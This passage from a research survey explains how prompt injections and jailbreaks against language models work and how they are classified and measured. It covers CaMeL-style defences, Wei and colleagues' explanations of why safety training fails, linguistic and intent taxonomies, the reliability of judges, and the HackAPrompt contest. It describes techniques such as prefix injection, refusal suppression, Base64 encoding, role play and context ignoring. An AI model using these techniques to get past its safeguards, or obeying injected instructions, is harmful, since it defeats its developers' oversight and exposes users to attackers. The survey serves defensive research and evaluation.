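Developers can do something similar for agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In one example, an agent searches a user's files for invoices and emails them to an accounting department. If a single model reads every file, an instruction in one file could make it send other files to an attacker. The paper instead proposes that a separate model examine each file and return only yes or no. An instruction in a malicious file can then do no more than cause that file to be counted as an invoice.

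Their daily schedule example lets more information through. A user asks an agent to email today's appointments to the boss. Before opening the calendar, the agent writes a short program that reads the appointments, has another model format them, and sends the result to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in an appointment can't change the recipient or add a step, but it can still change what the email says.

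The program resembles a parameterised query because its structure is fixed before the untrusted data arrive. It can give developers something like the parameterised prompt that Willison wanted, but for the whole system rather than inside the model. The resemblance ends when the program passes the data to another model, which may follow an instruction hidden in the data and return false text, whereas a database only compares a customer's name with other names.

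*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach in a system called CaMeL. A planning model writes the program from the user's request, an ordinary interpreter runs it, and a quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text. The interpreter also labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers. It checks these labels, called capabilities after the older computer-security idea, before it lets the program use a tool. Suppose a user asks for a confidential report to be sent to an address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has changed the address. The planned steps stay the same, but the interpreter can block the email if the new address isn't among the report's permitted readers.

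Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, the kinds of attack it is meant to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended system.

The guarantee has several gaps:

- An injection that only changes text, such as one that makes a summary misleading, is outside CaMeL's stated aims.
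- Information can leak through side channels, which are indirect signs such as whether a program stops with an error. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks themselves.
- The system trusts the user's own message, so it can give the wrong label to an attacker's text that the user has pasted in.
- Someone has to write the rules in advance. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) raises the question of where those rules should come from.

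Some tasks also require untrusted text to cause an action. If a user wants the agent to add any emailed meeting request to the calendar, the sender necessarily influences the calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but people who get many approval requests may stop reading them.

The measured results also come from a fixed set of attacks, as did the good scores of the twelve broken defences. Narisetty and colleagues, who develop security tools for agents, ran a more demanding test on Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. On a small open model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed around how Progent works succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such design, and it may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from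 45.2% to 27.1%.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a simplified version of CaMeL's principle. It tested agents that issue commands through a shell, a text interface to the operating system. Across five models, the researchers could not distinguish attack success rates with and without this defence. They don't extend this finding to every version of CaMeL. One possible reason for the weaker result is that a single shell command can do far more than a tool that only sends email, so it is harder to write a rule that allows useful commands and blocks harmful ones.

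### Removing the flaw or limiting its consequences

Developers can make prompt injection less likely, but they have no known lasting repair for it. A developer who takes the SQL analogy literally will wrongly expect to find the place where instructions and data mix and fix it permanently. Willison pointed out in 2022 that even a prompt that has resisted every attack so far may fail when the developer moves to a new version of the model.

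Treating the model as a confusable deputy means starting with the damage it could do. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the model has direct access to its tools. One rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A model reading a stranger's email would then have only the access that the developer would give the stranger. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries, and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

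Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies a particularly dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these blocks that route for stealing data, but it may also remove what made the agent useful, as when an email assistant can't open messages from strangers.

Strict limits would make a general-purpose agent such as the one in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which views web pages and clicks on a user's behalf, much less useful. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attacks to find weaknesses so that it can fix them before criminals use them. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

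The choice of analogy also affects how testers count successful attacks. If an appointment contains a hidden instruction that changes the wording of the email to the boss, a tester who counts obeyed instructions would record a success, but one who counts only actions the user didn't authorise would record a failure, because the agent sent the requested email to the right person.

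## Sorting jailbreaks by why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why safety-trained models still answer some harmful requests, both based on how developers train chat models. They used these explanations to sort jailbreaks by cause instead of technique.

### Competing objectives

Pretraining rewards a chat model for predicting text, instruction training rewards it for doing what users ask, and safety training rewards it for refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak can exploit the conflict between these objectives by using a prompt for which a refusal would score badly on the first two.

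Safety training doesn't erase the earlier objectives. OpenAI's InstructGPT method, which Wei and colleagues describe as the basis of GPT-4, trains a model to maximise, in simplified form,

R − βD + γL.

R is the score that a second model, which predicts human preferences, gives the model's answers. D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text, and β and γ are weights. A change that makes the model refuse more often may raise R but lower the total if it also makes the model's text much less like what its earlier training favoured.

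In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. The model complies because its training penalised refusing harmless instructions. It is then unlikely to refuse, since writers who have just agreed to something seldom refuse it in the next sentence. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the wording normally used to refuse. Wei and colleagues also classify popular role-play jailbreaks as cases of competing objectives, because these jailbreaks combine detailed instructions with a set opening for the model's answer.

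### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read some kinds without learning to refuse harmful requests written in them. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Large models probably learned to read Base64 during pretraining, but their safety training probably didn't include such unnatural text.

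Wei and colleagues explain ciphers, translation, synonyms and payload splitting in the same way. The class also includes methods other than obfuscation, such as asking for an unusual output format or placing a harmful request among several harmless ones.

### The 2023 tests

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 curated requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety testing. The companies had used such examples to improve their safety training, so it should have been hard to jailbreak the models with these requests.

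A second set contained 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated and that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer when asked directly. The researchers didn't look at this set until they had collected their data, so they couldn't have designed attacks to suit it. They ran only their three best attacks on it, and only against GPT-4 and Claude.

They labelled every answer by hand. "Good Bot" meant a refusal, "Bad Bot" meant a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, and "Unclear" meant anything else, such as a reply from a model that had failed to decode the prompt. They didn't grade accuracy, so a harmful answer full of mistakes still counted as a successful attack.

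The most successful attacks combined several simple ones and drew on both causes. On the 317 requests, the best single attack succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4 and 89% against Claude v1.3. The paper's headline figure of over 96% is higher because a request counts as broken if any of the attacks worked. By that rule, the three attacks broke 96% of those 317 requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. On the curated set, with 28 attacks, the figure was 100% for all three models. These models date from spring 2023, so the rates don't apply to current systems.

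To check their explanations, the researchers ran ablations, in which they changed one element of an attack and kept the rest. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of successes out of 32:

| Version of the attack | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefix injection with a phrase of agreement | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
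| Refusal suppression | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded request and encoded answer | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Encoded request only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded answer only | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Reversing the rules removed the whole effect of refusal suppression, and replacing the injected prefix with a neutral greeting removed most of the effect of prefix injection on the two OpenAI models. Both results would be expected if these jailbreaks work through competing objectives. On Claude v1.3, prefix injection failed with either opening, so the prefix ablation provides no evidence for that model.

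The encoding results are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues write that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the answer, but on GPT-4 the difference was only three successes to two, and on Claude encoding the answer worked better. Encoding both worked far better than encoding the request alone, which is hard to explain if the unfamiliar request causes the failure. They suggest that the opening of an answer, even a partly decoded one, influences whether the model refuses. But prefix injection, which they classify under competing objectives, exploits the same property.

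The ablations also show only that an element matters, not why. Safety training may have included few harmful requests that also dictated the wording of the answer. If so, prefix injection might have worked because it was unfamiliar, and mismatched generalisation would cause the same drop when the phrase changed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect because the models were proprietary.

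Claude's results on role play are better evidence that safety training can be narrow. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Of four role-play jailbreaks from a public website, three never worked on it and the fourth worked on three of 32 requests. Two of the jailbreaks also stopped Claude from answering a harmless question about a unicorn. Yet the model was still vulnerable to encoded requests and combined attacks.

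### Whether scale helps

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data alone won't remove either cause. Competing objectives come from what training optimises, so a larger model has the same conflict. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to introduce human values during pretraining. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a more capable model can read more kinds of text. The encoding attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly because the model couldn't read the requests, and 29 of its 32 answers were unclear. But role play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model, where the most successful role-play jailbreak succeeded on 31 requests, compared with 24 on GPT-4.

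Recent evidence supports the premise about reading ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance five Anthropic models lost under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. But the benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests, and the comparison doesn't show that stronger models are less likely to refuse harmful requests.

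Attack success rates don't consistently rise or fall with model size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven open models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and success rate. Larger models tended to be safer, but with only seven models the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion. In the three model series that *JailBound* (2026) examined, a middle-sized model was more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust to attacks that insert text into a model's reasoning. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because developers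 may also change the safety training from one model to the next.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Across more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models, attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker of fixed ability should therefore find newer models harder to jailbreak. However, more capable models were also better attackers, and someone who can use a model as strong as the target doesn't face that capability gap.

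### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". If a filter can't decode a cipher that the model can read, it can't recognise a harmful request written in that cipher.

The theorem about time-lock puzzles is a formal version of this argument, since it concerns filters that run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove that parity isn't always enough. If a model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with much more computing power than the model can't tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. Ordinary jailbreaks don't involve a shared key, though. Their practical objection applies more widely. A filter as powerful as the model would itself need safety training, and a developer could use it in place of the model.

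Using the model's own understanding is a way to approach parity with less compute. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reads the model's internal signals. It correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion against a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model with 8 billion parameters. The gap was smaller in other tests.

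A safeguard may misclassify a request even when it can read it. Zhu and colleagues report that an automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts. They suspect that the attack misleads the classifier by adding text while leaving the question unchanged.

Simple defences can still stop many attacks. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, prompting a model with a reminder to behave safely cut successful attacks from ten to two out of 20 on one model and from nine to one on another. The test used a fixed set of attacks and didn't measure whether the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests. Wei and colleagues present parity as a condition for complete protection, which is more plausible than requiring it for any useful protection.

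### The domain-based taxonomy of 2025

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, turn the two causes into regions of training data and add two more classes. The largest region is everything in the pretraining text. The preference data, which developers use to teach a model what people want, cover a smaller area, with one region of helpful responses and another of harmful ones. The four classes are:

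- Competing objectives, where the helpful and harmful regions overlap.
- Mismatched generalisation, where pretraining text lies outside the preference data.
- Lack of robustness, where the harmful region contains too few examples, so that a small change to a prompt can change the model's behaviour.
- Mixed attacks, which combine at least two of the other classes.

The robustness class includes automated searches, which try many rewordings or added strings until the model answers. *Jailbroken* left this kind of attack largely unexplored. The taxonomy lists 18 such methods for text and sorts them further, for example by whether the attacker needs white-box access and whether the result is readable. Knowing whether the result is readable is useful to defenders, because a filter can often detect an unreadable string because it is improbable, while a fluent rewording would pass the same check.

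Peláez-González and colleagues' evidence is that they could sort published attacks into the four classes. They ran no experiments and didn't examine any model's preference data. Without those data, it is hard to tell a region with too few examples (lack of robustness) from one with none (mismatched generalisation).

The two schemes also classify similar attacks differently. *Jailbroken* puts replacing words with synonyms under mismatched generalisation, but the 2025 taxonomy treats it as a robustness attack. The 2025 taxonomy also assigns the paper by Kang and colleagues to competing objectives and robustness, whereas *Jailbroken* uses payload splitting from that paper as an example of mismatched generalisation.

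Forced openings are also classified in different ways. If an attacker can write the start of the model's answer directly, Peláez-González and colleagues call it mismatched generalisation. If the attacker asks the model to write the same words, Wei and colleagues call it competing objectives. Only the second version depends on the model following an instruction, but in both the model continues from a phrase of agreement. Some automated searches look for a string that produces such an opening. These attacks could belong to any of the three basic classes, depending on whether one considers the string's unfamiliarity, the opening it produces, or how small a change it makes.

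### Looking for the causes inside a model

A model's internal signals might help test these causes. If objectives compete, the signals should indicate that a request is harmful even though the model fails to refuse it. If safety training hasn't generalised to a disguised request, the signals may not indicate any harm.

Researchers can look for such a signal by giving a model many harmful and harmless prompts and calculating the difference between its average internal states,

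v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The further a new prompt's internal state lies along v, the more the model treats the prompt like the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing the model's state along the harmfulness direction made the model judge harmless prompts to be harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction made the model refuse, usually without changing its judgement of whether the prompt was harmful. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, as expected if they exploit competing objectives.

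*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Giving the model a persona weakened refusal but not the harmfulness signal, which fits competing objectives. Disguising the request as code weakened both, which fits mismatched generalisation. The third attack, automated rewording, weakened the harmfulness signal and activated refusal, yet the model answered, a combination that neither cause predicts.

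This is some of the best evidence that different jailbreaks make models fail in different ways, but it doesn't show which part of training caused the failures. A model might detect harm in an encoded request because of what it learned in pretraining, and still answer because safety training never taught it to refuse requests in that form. That would be mismatched generalisation with the harmfulness signal intact. A more direct test would add one kind of disguised request to the safety training, or change only the weight given to refusals, and check which attacks stop working. Chua and colleagues cut the average attack success rate by more than a factor of four by retraining their models, but they strengthened the two signals together, so the improvement can't be attributed to fixing one cause.

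Other studies reach different conclusions even about whether jailbroken models recognise harm. *JailbreakLens* (2024) concluded that different jailbreaks work in the same basic way, by making the model treat a harmful prompt as safe. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite an earlier study in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. They doubt that one explanation can cover every case, so they look for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a model refuse a particular jailbreak. On a Llama model, they needed about six changes on average. Their method gives causal evidence about a single answer, but it identifies concepts inside the trained model rather than faults in its training.

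Researchers usually assign Wei and colleagues' two labels by looking at the prompt. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does this when it sorts attacks for its experiments. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) go further and treat a successful attack as evidence for mismatched generalisation. Their combined attack worked in five of seven categories of harm on one small OpenAI model, while one of its components, used alone, worked in only one category. They infer that safety training had covered the components but not the combination. However, that component presents the request as educational, which they list as an example of competing objectives. Their results would fit competing objectives equally well.

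## Sorting jailbreaks by level of language and by intent

Linguists study language at several levels, including spelling, vocabulary, grammar, meaning, and how context affects understanding. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2024) sorts jailbreaks by the level at which the attacker works, and separately by what the attacker wants. Its first version was posted in May 2023, three months after Kang and colleagues compared jailbreaks to attacks on software.

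They use "jailbreak" broadly. In a follow-up paper, *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), Rao, Choudhury and Aditya call prompt injection "an alternative term for jailbreak". Many attacks in the original paper are meant to divert an application from the task its developer set, such as translation, so in Willison's terms they are prompt injections.

### The five levels

| Level | What the attacker works on | Examples |
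|---|---|---|
| Orthographic | How the text is written | Base64, altered spelling, another script |
| Lexical | Which words or strings appear | Added strings that affect the model whether or not they make sense |
| Morpho-syntactic | How words form sentences | Unfinished text for the model to complete |
| Semantic | What the text means | A direct order, or worked examples of the behaviour the attacker wants |
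| Pragmatic | How context changes what the text does | Role play, persuasion, repetition, indirect requests |

Suppose an application translates everything into French, and a user wants it to write a poem instead. The user could encode the request (orthographic), order the application to write a poem (semantic), or describe a scene in which a translator has to recite one (pragmatic).

Linguistic levels are more precise than some of the program analogies. Kang and colleagues' "obfuscation", for instance, covers both misspellings and synonyms, which a linguist would put on different levels. An attack's level also gives a rough idea of which defences might help, since a filter that decodes text is useful mainly against orthographic attacks.

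A jailbreak's level of language doesn't explain why the model complies. A request in Base64 counts as orthographic whether the model answers because its safety training never covered Base64, as Wei and colleagues think, or for another reason.

### Technique and intent as separate axes

Rao and colleagues distinguish three intents. Information leakage means getting text that the application should keep private, such as the developer's instructions. Misaligned content is output that the developer or the model's provider doesn't allow. Performance degradation means making the application do its job badly.

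The taxonomy classifies intent separately from technique because the same technique can serve different goals. A role-play prompt or an encoded prompt might extract the developer's instructions or produce a hateful joke. A single list of classes would have to ignore either technique or intent, or include a class for each of the 15 combinations.

Research on SQL injection offers a precedent. *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures* (Halfond, Viegas and Orso, 2006) defines ten intents and lists the relevant ones under each type of attack. For example, an attacker can make a condition in a database query always true to get past a login, find vulnerable input fields, or extract data. Several other types of attack can also extract data.

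The line between technique and intent isn't always clear, though. Halfond and colleagues include "evading detection" among their intents, but they describe it as a group of techniques, and few attackers would want to evade detection for its own sake. The three intents for language models have a different problem, because one output can fit two of them. If a translation application prints its developer's instructions instead of a translation, it has both leaked information and failed to do its task. Testers know which result they wanted, but someone who finds the prompt in an application's logs has to guess.

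*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a newer scheme, classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions. The dimensions may be related, but each must identify a distinct factor that affects which defences apply or how well they work. Intent seems to meet this standard. A developer worried about leaks can search the output for the application's own instructions, but catching misaligned content takes a classifier that recognises many kinds of harm.

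Rao and colleagues also record whether the attack comes from the user or from a "man in the middle", a third party who inserts text between the user and the model.

### Whether the five levels cover every attack

Rao and colleagues claim that the five levels are exhaustive for attackers who have no access to the model's parameters. They don't claim this for the sub-types, such as role play, since people keep inventing new ones.

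The claim that the five levels are exhaustive is plausible for written prompts. An attacker who can't change the model's parameters can only change the text, and any change to a text affects its spelling, words, grammar, meaning or use. But a scheme can easily be exhaustive if one of its classes is very broad. Pragmatics covers nearly everything about how context affects language, so almost any attack that doesn't fit the other four levels can be classed as pragmatic.

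The claim is also less certain for models that accept more than text. Someone speaking to a model could disguise a word by changing how they pronounce it, but the scheme leaves out phonology, the level of language that covers pronunciation. It also has no obvious place for images. Attacks through speech or images don't require access to the model's parameters.

Many attacks fit more than one category. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) observes that attackers usually combine several techniques in one jailbreak, so it labels each component, which it calls a "primitive", and describes how the components fit together. A role-play prompt in Base64 would have two components, the role play (pragmatic) and the encoding (orthographic). A tester who could assign only one label would have to drop one of them, and might then credit the role play with a success that depended on the encoding. The paper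 says its list of techniques isn't exhaustive.

A complete list of the five levels is of limited use to a tester. Trying one attack from each level would reveal little about the other attacks on that level, because the sub-types are open-ended and can work quite differently. For example, a direct order and a set of worked examples are both semantic attacks, but a model might resist the first and follow the second.

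### The experiment

Rao and colleagues wrote 55 attacks by hand and combined them with material for translation, text classification, summarisation and code generation tasks to make about 3,700 prompts. They collected 33,705 outputs by running these prompts on nine models, including several of OpenAI's GPT models and the open models OPT, BLOOM and FLAN-T5-XXL.

The test is smaller than its number of prompts suggests. Each attack appears in about 68 prompts on average, and each of the five levels has an average of only 11 attacks. One unusually effective or ineffective attack could therefore noticeably change its level's result, however many texts the researchers combined it with.

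People labelled 800 of the outputs. For the full set, Rao and colleagues used two automatic methods: GPT-4 and programmed checks on whether an output had the properties its task required. The two methods agreed on 20,603 outputs, or 61%.

### How much the judges really agreed

Two judges who labelled outputs at random would still agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

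κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one chooses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the example of two obstetricians who classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agreed on 17, or 85%. One had called 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance alone would have produced agreement on

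0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52,

and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.69.

The same calculation for the two automatic judges uses the table in which Rao and colleagues compare their verdicts. Chance agreement comes to 51.5%, so

κ = (0.611 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.20.

Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreements. The judges disagreed on 38.9% of the outputs, only about a fifth less than the 48.5% expected from two judges labelling at random.

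The people who labelled the 800 outputs reached a kappa of 0.6. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so if chance agreement was 50%, they agreed on 80% of the outputs. On a widely used scale, which *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies to doctors' readings of shoulder injuries, 0.6 is "moderate" agreement and 0 to 0.20 is "slight". The scale's boundaries are arbitrary, but the gap between the people and the automatic judges is large.

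If each output has one correct verdict, at least one judge was wrong whenever they disagreed, which happened on 13,102 outputs. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 38.9%, so the worse judge was wrong at least 19.4% of the time, though kappa doesn't show which judge that was.

Some of the disagreements may not be errors, because the two judges measure slightly different things. Suppose an attack makes the translation application produce gibberish. A programmed check would correctly find that the output isn't a translation, while a judge looking for the poem the attacker wanted would correctly find that the attack failed. Better judges wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it comes from the definition of success.

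### What this does to a ranking of attacks

An unreliable judge doesn't necessarily spoil a ranking. Suppose a judge recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

f + (s − f)p.

As long as s is larger than f, and both are the same for every class of attack, a class with a higher true rate also gets a higher measured rate, though the judge's errors make the differences between classes look smaller.

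The order of classes by success rate can change if the judge is less accurate on some classes than others. Suppose role play truly succeeds 30% of the time and encoded requests 40%. In both classes, the judge wrongly labels 10% of failures as successes. It correctly labels 90% of the successes for role play but only 60% for encoded requests, perhaps because some of the answers are also in code. The measured rates are then 34% for role play and 30% for encoded requests, which reverses the true order.

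Errors of this kind are likely when the classes are levels of language, because the levels differ in the features that a judge has to read. The overall kappa of 0.20 doesn't show how the disagreements are distributed across the levels. Ranking the five levels from these data would require a check against human labels within each level, and 800 labels divided among five levels, four tasks and nine models come to fewer than five per combination.

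### The jailbreak paradox

Rao and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call a paradox. A capable language model is the obvious choice for judging thousands of outputs, but it can be jailbroken too. An attack that works on the model under test may also mislead the judge into recording the attack as a failure.

Programmed checks avoid this problem because they can't be persuaded, but they catch only the failures their programmers anticipated. For example, a check that tests only whether an output is in French would accept a French poem as a translation. People are harder to fool, but they are too slow to check 33,705 outputs.

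One precaution is to hide the attack from the judge by showing it only the original request and the response, as the formal definition of a jailbreak does. This helps only partly, because the response can also mislead a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the outputs could raise the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A judge that normally missed 10 of every 100 harmful answers could then miss 34, and the measured number of successes would fall from 90 to 66 although the answers were just as harmful. When Eiras and colleagues altered the outputs specifically to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful output as safe. Telling a judge what to count as unsafe may not help much either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13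 judges seldom changed their verdicts to fit a definition that differed from their own.

A misled judge will often make a model look safer than it is, so the paradox gives more reason to doubt low jailbreak success rates than high ones. High rates can still be too high, because judges can also count useless answers as harmful.

### Two attempts at a proof

*Jailbreak Paradox*, which is labeled a work in progress, tries to formalize this difficulty in two theorems. The first is that some models have no reliable jailbreak classifier. The proof starts with G, "the most powerful LLM possible that can be jailbroken", where power includes accuracy and alignment. If G had a reliable classifier, a developer could combine the two and replace every jailbroken answer with a refusal. The combined model would be more powerful than G, which contradicts the assumption that G was the most powerful.

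The argument has a gap. A perfect classifier would give a combined model that nobody can jailbreak, and that model could be more powerful than every jailbreakable model without contradiction. The proof would work if G were the most powerful model of any kind, but it would then need the assumption that attackers can jailbreak even that model, which is most of what it was supposed to prove. Ball and colleagues' result on filters is much firmer because it rests on standard cryptographic assumptions.

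The second theorem is that a weaker model can never detect all jailbreaks of a stronger one, where "stronger" means at least as good at everything and better at something. The argument is that a jailbreak can depend on an ability the weaker model lacks, such as reading a particular language. This can happen, and the argument resembles Wei and colleagues' case for safety-capability parity, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. A model that is slightly worse at chess and equal at everything else might detect jailbreaks just as well. Recognising a harmful answer can also be easier than writing one.

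The paper tests the second theorem with three jailbreaks translated into Tamil. It uses three models with very different scores on a Tamil benchmark: Llama-2 (22.7 out of 100), Tamil-Llama (51.2), and GPT-4o (88.2). Tamil-Llama is a version of Llama-2 with further training on Tamil. Each model answered all three prompts and then judged all nine answers. The paper checks these judgments against its authors' own reading of the answers.

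| Judge | Correct on Llama-2's answers | Correct on Tamil-Llama's answers | Correct on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tamil-Llama | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The strongest model was the best judge, as the theorem suggests, but it did no better than Tamil-Llama on its own answers. The test was also tiny, with nine answers, only two of which came from a successful jailbreak. Llama-2 hadn't understood any of the prompts, so its score of zero shows that a model can't judge text in a language it barely knows. It would be more useful to know whether a somewhat weaker model that reads Tamil well could judge GPT-4o, but a test of these three models can't show that.

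The authors conclude from the theorems that fixed sets of test prompts are useful only for weak models, and that researchers should concentrate on finding new attacks, because prevention "is not difficult" once an attack is known. Looking for new attacks is sensible, but the claim about prevention is too optimistic. Role play was well known by early 2023, and Wei and colleagues still got it to work on GPT-4 that year. Researchers who look for new attacks also need a reliable way to tell when one has worked. The authors could do this by hand for their nine Tamil answers.

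## Taxonomies built from attacks that people wrote

Kang, Wei, Rao and their colleagues each started from a theory about programs, training or language and sorted attacks to fit it. Other researchers start by collecting attacks that people have written, then group the similar ones and name the groups. The resulting classes depend on whose attacks they collect and what they count as similar.

### HackAPrompt

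In May and June 2023, more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries entered HackAPrompt, an online contest to attack language models. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and the more than 600,000 prompts it produced.

Each of the ten challenges inserted the competitor's text into a developer's prompt for a task such as translating a sentence or inventing a film title. To win, the competitor had to make the model output either the exact phrase "I have been PWNED" or a secret key hidden in the developer's prompt. Some challenges also blocked certain words. Competitors could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or the open model FlanT5-XXL. They solved nine challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

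The organisers scored each successful prompt as

m × d × (100,000 − length),

where d is the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10, and length is the number of tokens. The multiplier m was 2 for ChatGPT, which had proved harder to attack in early tests, and 1 for the other models. A 500-token prompt would lose only 0.5% of its score under this formula, but the worked example in the paper uses 10,000 instead of 100,000, which makes the loss 5%. Prizes came to $37,500.

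The prompts come from two sources, an interface where competitors could experiment and the entries they submitted for scoring:

| Source | Prompts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test interface | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Submitted entries | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

Neither rate measures how vulnerable the models were. Competitors had usually tested a prompt before they submitted it, and the test interface collected spam and random characters. Prompts on the test interface succeeded at almost the same rate against all three models, 7% to 8%, but the models weren't necessarily equally secure, because competitors chose which model to attack and had a reason to spend more effort on ChatGPT, which earned double points.

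The 29 techniques in the taxonomy came from earlier papers as well as the contest. Schulhoff and colleagues first listed techniques from those papers, which included work by Kang's and Rao's groups. They merged duplicates, renamed some techniques with confusingly similar names, and added new ones they had seen in the contest. They then broke the techniques into parts.

Schulhoff and colleagues' taxonomy is a network with two kinds of link. One connects a technique to a broader technique, such as typos to obfuscation. The other connects a technique to its components. For example, a "special case" attack claims that an exception applies and usually contains a simple instruction. The network suits combined attacks better than a list that allows one label per prompt. It also includes Wei and colleagues' two causes of failure, although Schulhoff and colleagues suspect that one of them, "competing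 objectives", is too broad to be useful because almost any successful injection could be an example.

To find out which techniques were common, the researchers had GPT-4 label 1,000 of the prompts. Almost every prompt contained a simple instruction or a compound one (two or more instructions together). The paper is inconsistent about which technique was the next most common. In the text it is "context ignoring", which tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, but in a figure caption it is "context continuation", which adds an instruction as if it belonged to the developer's prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 75% of the time, so the order of the less common techniques is uncertain anyway.

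### What a harmless target phrase can show

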